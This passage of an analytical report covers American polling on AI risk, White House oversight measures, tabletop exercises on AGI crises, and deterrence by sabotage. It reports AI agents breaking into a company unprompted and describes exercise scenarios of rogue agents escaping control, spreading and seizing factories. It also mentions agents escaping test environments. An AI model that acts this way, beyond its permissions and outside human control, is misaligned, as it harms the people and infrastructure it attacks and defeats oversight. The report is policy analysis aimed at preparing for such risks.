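| Reuters/Ipsos | 30 September–5 October | Registered voters | 62% say AI could get out of control and risk humanity's future |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | Published in October | Adults | 33% see a high risk of human extinction |

A newspaper could use this table to report that most Americans fear extinction or that most do not. The figures conflict less than they seem to, as with the surveys on whether AI has experiences. Quinnipiac would probably count someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% among the worried, and The Argument would not. It would be a serious mistake to read the difference between 52% in March and 73% in late September as a 21-point rise in fear.

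Ipsos's polls show how much the answer options affect the results. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good, so nearly everybody took a side. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll a few weeks earlier, 39% said its impact was negative, 11% said it was positive, and the remaining half were unsure or gave no answer. Annenberg let people answer that the good and bad effects would be equal, and 35% did.

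Many people fear harms that AI could cause without being AGI. In October, 84% of voters told Reuters/Ipsos that AI threatened American workers, while 60% said the same of illegal immigration. In June, 53% of Americans were worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, according to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). In Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, named job losses as his main concern and imagined self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock. Such trucks need only narrow AI. He also brought up the film "Terminator", so one person can have both kinds of fear.

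People also tend to worry more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a similar pattern from a CBS/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. The survey ran on 16–18 September, two months after hundreds of AI agents broke into a company without anyone telling them to. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but a larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others.

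### Slower, but not stopped

Support for halting AI depends on which other answers pollsters offer. A Politico poll by Public First found that 48% of adults favoured a pause in developing more advanced models, 31% favoured continuing, and 22% did not know. When Quinnipiac offered four options, including a slowdown, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS/YouGov also found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slower development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad.

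Amodei had asked for roughly what most of these people wanted, but he probably didn't persuade them. In September 2023, 63% of American voters already thought regulation should actively prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*. That question was stronger than most of the 2026 ones, and the think tank that paid for the poll works on AI policy. Still, the poll shows that opposition to machines smarter than people was common three years before anyone at OpenAI said "we're there".

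Competition with China gives Americans a reason to want faster AI development, but it matters less to them than politicians often assume. Most people told CBS/YouGov that the United States must develop AI faster than China. But when Reuters/Ipsos made people choose, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. Slightly under half of adults told AP-NORC that competing with China should be a high priority for the government, while about eight in ten said the same about keeping AI under human control. Many Americans evidently want the United States to stay ahead of China and also want AI development to slow down.

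Democrats and Republicans share concerns about AI, but to different degrees. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. In the Politico poll, 58% of people on the left and 44% on the right supported a pause, though 17% of each group thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter regulation.

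Republicans seem to have become less worried than Democrats about the most extreme outcomes. In the Fox News poll at the start of March, 58% of Republicans were highly concerned that AI would take control of humans, a higher share than among all voters. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, against 40% of Democrats. The two polls asked different questions of different groups, so the comparison is only suggestive, but Pew's longer series also shows concern falling among Republicans since 2023 and rising among Democrats. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and some of his supporters have probably adopted his view. If so, his opinion of AI risk influenced Republicans more than any demonstration of what AI can do.

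### What Washington did

During Xi's visit, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. China's statement used a milder name, the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to a September report in The Express Tribune. Of the two measures, the incident channel more clearly resembles a response to events like the Hugging Face breach. A government that learns that foreign agents have broken into one of its companies would want to know quickly whether another government had sent them, and it does not need to decide whether the agents were AGI.

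Trump's order of 29 September changed the government's term for all AI systems without judging whether any of them had reached or surpassed AGI. It directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official correspondence and other documents that are not laws, according to IANS, an Indian news agency summarising an analysis by India Narrative. AI researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a system that far exceeds human ability, but under the order an agency could have to apply the term to a simple program that sorts its mail.

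The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to submit legislative language for a federal definition of "Super Intelligence", so the government adopted the term before defining it. The definition will matter more than the name if Congress ever uses it. A broad definition could place old and harmless software under rules meant for the most powerful systems. Under a strict one, agencies would be using "Super Intelligence" for systems that don't meet the government's own definition. Either would also confuse polling, since the term could soon mean ordinary AI to a civil servant and a machine far more intelligent than humans to everyone else.

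Also on 29 September, leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to IANS, the one-page document asks each company for four layers of oversight: internal controls, a safety team, audits or evaluations by independent outsiders, and a board committee that checks that the company fixes any problems. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties, and Reuters noted that it states no consequences for a company that ignores it.

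Suppose an auditor finds that a company's agents can escape their test environment. Under the accord, the safety team should deal with the problem, and the committee should check that it has. If the company releases the model anyway, the accord gives the government no way to stop it. According to the analysis that IANS summarises, Washington will depend on the companies' assurances until it can assess advanced systems itself. None of the accord's four layers gives government testers a role, which supports that conclusion, though it may be slightly unfair to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that grew out of the safety institute announced in 2023.

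In October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the head of the American intelligence services, in charge. Its job is to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States the world leader in AI. The Czech news site iDNES.cz (2026) reports that officials and the companies had agreed on some dates by December. The companies promised to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and the White House said it wanted the oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027 to judge whether the companies were keeping to the accord. iDNES.cz describes this committee as independent, while IANS describes it as part of a company's board. This matters because directors who judge their own company have good reasons to be lenient.

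The administration's stated reasons were mostly about competition and the economy. Trump has resisted slowing AI down because he thinks China would gain an advantage. When Reuters asked about voters' fears for their jobs, a White House official said the priority was a booming economy with many opportunities for workers and little short-term disruption to them. These arguments would have been the same if Astra had been far less capable. The accord, however, is about safety, and its timing, 17 days after Amodei's essay, suggests that the public argument over slowing down had some influence. It is also the kind of measure a president who opposes regulation could accept most easily.

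Public opinion seems to have had little effect on how strong the measures were. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, but the accord requires nothing. By early October, 57% of registered voters, including a third of Republicans, thought the Trump administration was not taking AI risks seriously enough, or not seriously at all. In May, two-thirds of Americans had already told CBS/YouGov that government policy certainly or probably would not ensure appropriate use of AI, according to CBS News (2026).

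Members of Congress were more willing to talk about catastrophe. In September Sanders proposed a bill to ban the development of artificial superintelligence. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, called for mandatory safeguards and a "comprehensive testing regime". Sanders's bill concerns a machine that does not exist yet, so he could support it even if he thought Brockman was wrong about Astra. By early October Congress had not agreed on any AI safety legislation, and the House was in recess until November. Voters who wanted action had no obvious party to support. AP-NORC found that 23% of respondents trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither.

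### Fear without urgency

Some people who worry about AGI expect public attitudes to change suddenly. They argue that most people have never really imagined a machine with its own goals, and that today's chatbots, which forget conversations and wait for instructions, don't help them imagine one. Once people use a system that remembers them, pursues plans and acts without being asked, a few will become frightened and warn their friends. Concern could then spread within weeks, as it did at the start of the COVID pandemic.

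Opinion barely moved in the polls of September 2026, even though the Hugging Face breach involved hundreds of agents acting on their own. This does little to refute the argument, because hardly anybody encountered those agents directly. People read about them, much as they had read about AI risks for years. Most people were also already worried by then, so a breach that confirmed their fears would not have changed many answers. In addition, the argument mainly predicts a change in urgency, and the questions that pollsters repeated were mostly about belief.

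In The Argument's early June poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction without ranking AI as a priority, which leaves about 2% who did both. So roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction ranked AI highly, compared with about one in eighteen of everyone else. The figures are rounded, so the gap may not be real. Either way, expecting extinction seems to have had almost no effect on what voters wanted politicians to work on.

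Some of these voters may not have meant their answer very seriously, since telling a pollster that the world will end has no consequences for them. Others may believe it but see nothing useful to do. Theusch said he had no way to control AI, and that "It's going to evolve." Neither group would be likely to respond to another announcement by OpenAI. To find out whether the autumn's events changed anything, repeating The Argument's question about priorities would be much more useful than asking another question about extinction.

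AI became a significant issue in the campaign for the November midterm elections, though often for local reasons. Data centres are noisy and push up electricity bills, and about two-thirds of Americans in the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll opposed building more of them. People who live near a data centre can be angry about AI without having any view on what it can do.

Meanwhile, most people's lives had not changed much. Nearly nine in ten voters told Fox News in March that AI would change how people live in the next few years, but 53% said it was not very or not at all useful in their daily lives. By October, Americans were almost evenly split on whether AI was good or bad for them personally (50% to 49%), while a clear majority thought it was bad for society. This gap is common when people know their own circumstances but learn about everyone else's from the news. Only 21% had used AI or planned to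 use it to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot.

Investment also continued. In March, four of the largest technology companies planned to spend a combined $650 billion, and in September data-centre construction was still boosting the economy. Anthropic's shares began trading in November, two months after its chief executive had asked the industry to slow down and one of its researchers had resigned over the risk of extinction. The calm markets suggest that few investors expected governments to act on the public's wish for slower development. They don't show that people rejected Brockman's claim, because someone who believed that AGI had arrived might have bought those shares eagerly.

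## Government exercises and plans for an apparent AGI

Since at least 2018, researchers have run tabletop exercises about advanced AI, in which players act as governments or companies and talk through an invented crisis. RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, has probably run the largest series. Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total in the hundreds.

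### RAND's "Day After" exercises

A "Day After" exercise lasts two hours and requires no preparation. Ten to sixteen people usually play the president's senior national security advisers. They hear about a crisis set in the near future and discuss what to recommend. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse, and they discuss it again.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario that opens with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out, have spread around the world, and have begun taking over factories.

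| What the players did | Groups, out of four |
|---|---|
| Tried to work out who was responsible, and whether China was involved | 4 |
| Wanted to shut down vulnerable machines and infrastructure | 4 |
| Wanted to cooperate with China once they knew AI agents were to blame | 4 |
| Looked for ways to attack the agents | 4 |
| Discussed how the public would react | 2 |
| Doubted that ordinary communications would still be safe to use | 1 |

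It mattered who was responsible because the best responses to each possible attacker were incompatible. If China had launched the attack, the players considered it an act of war and wanted to head off further Chinese action, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, the players wanted China in a broad coalition. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help within days to lock down networks. A wrong guess in the first week could therefore ruin the right response a week later. The players also looked for steps that would make sense in every case, such as better defences for critical infrastructure.

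The players' uncertainty was realistic. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about a year later, neither company knew at first.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) uses a scenario closer to the problem of apparent AGI. In six runs, players first read intelligence reports that China would spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed to have crossed a performance threshold that amounted to AGI, and asked the government for support.

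The players had to judge whether these claims were true, and their advice also depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought the first country to reach it would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, even if the government had to bypass its usual procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Players often recommended investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving AI companies access to classified data. A company that could gain these benefits by announcing AGI would have a strong reason to do so early.

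*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model backed by the players' own government, for cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download. The officials had no trustworthy way to test FlowGPT themselves, so they had to rely on what its developer told them about the risks. They also debated whether they were facing a national crisis.

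### Intelligence Rising and the limits of role-play

The game Intelligence Rising simulates a long competition rather than a single emergency. Teams play as the United States, China and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop radically transformative AI. It began as a free-form exercise in 2018 and became a more structured game in 2019.

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within about an hour, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Facilitators who ran the game for nearly four years from September 2020 often saw teams reach international agreements and then struggle to maintain them. These lessons come from the facilitators' experience, so they are a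 poor guide to how often real governments would do the same.

The Paris game also shows a general weakness of role-play. The players' choice to block the exports is some evidence of how people behave under pressure. But the moderator decided that the choice raised the risk of invasion, so that outcome reflects only what the game's designers believe.

RAND's method has a similar problem. Its researchers set out to learn which capabilities players wished the government had, so the players were likely to ask for more. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) drew on ten exercises with 119 participants and also proposed more monitoring, early warning and intelligence work. The players may well be right, but the exercises did not make them weigh these capabilities against other uses of the money.

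Officials were also a minority in the cyberattack scenario, where 17 of the 50 players were current or former government principals or staff and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All 11 players in one run had government experience, but only one of 12 did in another. RAND mostly looked for people whose work or interests involved AI or national security. An official who thinks AGI is nonsense might have declined to play, but could still be involved in responding to a real crisis.

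The scenario also gives players no practice at recognising a false alarm, because the attack is real and the second turn confirms that AI agents caused it. A useful variation on Two Moonshots would have the company's claim prove false after the players have acted on it, so that they could find out which of their decisions they could reverse.

### How a false alarm could lead to an attack

A false alarm would be more dangerous between rival states than within one government. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI could threaten security in five ways:

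- **Wonder weapons:** AGI might suddenly provide a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that leaves an enemy unable to retaliate in kind.
- **Systemic shifts:** power might move towards the states that adopt AGI best.
- **Empowered nonexperts:** AGI might guide amateurs through the steps of making dangerous weapons.
- **Artificial entities:** an AGI might act as an independent power, possibly beyond human control.
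- **Instability:** the race to build AGI might itself cause a conflict.

Instability is the only one of these that does not require a very capable machine. Mitre warned that governments will respond to "perceived capabilities" as well as real ones. This could happen in four steps:

1. A state sees signs that a rival is close to AGI. The rival might be building an enormous data centre, or its leading researchers might have stopped publishing.
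2. The state cannot verify the signs, because the model is on the rival's computers. The rival's word is worth little, since it might exaggerate to impress people or deny everything to avoid an attack.
3. The state expects a lasting disadvantage. If AGI speeds up research, the rival's lead could grow every month.
4. The state considers acting first, while it still can.

The rival may then notice the preparations and respond by hiding its work or hurrying to finish it, which would give the first state more to worry about.

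A rough calculation shows how little certainty the last step might require. Let p be the probability that the rival is about to reach AGI, L the loss the state expects if it does, s the chance that sabotage would prevent this, and C the cost of the sabotage, including any retaliation. Acting looks better than doing nothing if

p × s × L > C

Suppose, using invented numbers, that L is 100, s is 0.5 and C is 5. The state would then act whenever p is above 10%, even if it thought there was nearly a 90% chance of a false alarm. If its only option were a missile strike with a C of 40, it would need p to be above 80%. More generally, leaders can justify quiet sabotage on much weaker evidence than a missile strike because sabotage does less damage.

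The calculation leaves out the option of waiting to learn more, which usually has some value unless leaders think time is running out. The result also depends heavily on L, the loss from coming second. Mitre notes that in military history, adopting a new technology well has tended to matter more than achieving it first. A government that accepted this would expect a smaller loss and have less reason to attack.

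### Deterrence through sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) argue that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to use superintelligence to dominate the others, its rivals would spy on the project, secretly degrade the model's training, or attack the data centre's cooling and power. Bombing the data centre would be close to the last resort. Because every state would expect this, none would try. Hendrycks and colleagues think the superpowers are already in this position, whether or not they have recognised it.

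The main objection to MAIM is that neither side could tell when the other had reached the threshold for AGI. A country can usually detect a nuclear attack and then retaliate. Under MAIM, it has to act before its rival builds AGI, and Mitre and Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* calls the threshold "unknown, potentially unknowable".

*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), a blog post about a RAND study, accepts RAND's version of this objection but argues that the study contradicts itself by also proposing a national intelligence centre to monitor rivals' AI. The two positions are compatible, because intelligence that is right 70% of the time would help a president plan but would be far too unreliable to justify bombing a data centre.

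Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this, writing that a state can expect to lose its project if any rival "believes it poses an unacceptable risk", and that "rumors alone can spark fears". They also list setting thresholds and watching rivals among the "wicked problems", which have no purely technical solution. They hope the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept inspections, perhaps by AI programs that report only whether a site is breaking agreed limits. Inspections would help if states could agree on those limits, but a data centre that runs a chatbot for millions of customers can also be used to train a new model.

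Their preference for covert attacks also makes sabotage hard to recognize, because training runs are unpredictable even without interference. A victim that mistakes sabotage for an ordinary fault learns nothing about its rival's resolve. It could also blame a rival for an ordinary fault and retaliate against a country that had done nothing.

### Dismissing a true report

A government could make the opposite mistake and ignore a true report because earlier ones were false. Suppose a minister starts with no idea how often claims of AGI are true, and then sees n of them fail. A standard estimate, Laplace's rule of succession, gives

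chance that the next claim is true = 1 / (n + 2)

The estimate falls from 20% after three false claims to 10% after eight. Lowering it this way assumes that all the claims are alike, but a claim about a much better system deserves more attention than a claim about its predecessor, even if the same company makes both.

A record of false claims is also weak evidence about how far away AGI is, because any claim made before AGI arrives is false, whether it is one year away or fifty. The record shows which companies and commentators are too quick to announce AGI, but to judge the next claim properly, the minister needs someone who can test the system.

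### What governments can check for themselves

| Body | How it gets access | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, Britain | Companies agree to let it test models, sometimes before release | It cannot demand access or stop a release |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, United States | Voluntary agreements with companies | It cannot demand access or stop a release |
| AI Office of the European Commission | It can ask for documents and for access to a model, including its source code | Binding since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

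The British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release in late 2024. The institutes measured what the models could do in biology, hacking and software development, but did not try to decide whether either was AGI.

The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports on a meeting of security and AI experts with two members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu. The participants disagreed about what AGI means, but broadly agreed that the risks do not depend on a single milestone. An official protecting a power grid needs to know whether a model can break into it, and can find out without defining AGI.

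The EU has much stronger powers. Its AI Office can evaluate a model to check that a company follows the rules when the company's documents are not enough to show this, or to investigate serious risks, especially after a warning from the EU's scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts to do the testing. The Commission can also require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

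But these powers apply to models on the European market. They may not cover a model that a company uses only internally, such as the unreleased one behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and they certainly wouldn't cover a foreign military project.

No government has a legal right to test a rival state's secret model. The American center could evaluate DeepSeek's models on its own servers in 2025 because anyone could download them. A rival that thought its model gave it a decisive advantage would be unlikely to publish it. Official testing is therefore most useful for checking claims by domestic companies and least useful for assessing a rival's secret model, the case that could lead to sabotage.

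### Agreeing on thresholds in advance

In January 2025, the Special Competitive Studies Project (2025), an American think tank, proposed judging how close the United States and China were to AGI by comparing their language models, private investment, new AI companies and patents, among other things. This information is fairly easy to collect, but it measures the size of a country's AI industry better than its distance from AGI. A secret government programme, for example, might produce no patents or start-ups.

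*AI National Security Scenarios*, from a spring 2025 workshop that Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted, urged governments to prepare for a range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent figures signed a public call for governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. The officials in the European exercises wanted thresholds agreed in advance for when an AI incident becomes a national crisis.

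A workable threshold would have to specify a test, who runs it, and what the government does if a model passes. For example, a cabinet might agree to meet within two days if an independent laboratory finds that a model can break into a well-defended network without human help. Ministers could agree on the threshold before any particular company stood to gain or lose from the result. But they would have to revise it often, since the best comparable score on ARC-AGI-3 more than doubled in six weeks in 2026.

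Governments should also require stronger evidence for actions that would do more harm if the alarm were false. Weak evidence is enough to call a cabinet meeting, since a false alarm would waste only an afternoon. Sabotaging another country's data centre could start a war, so it would require far stronger evidence than governments can currently collect about a rival.

Contacting the rival is another response that takes little effort. All four groups in the cyberattack scenario thought a back channel to China, set up in advance, would help with a rogue AI. The two governments agreed to a channel for AI incidents in September 2026. The channel could help with an accident that both sides want to contain, but a state secretly close to AGI would have little reason to answer truthfully.
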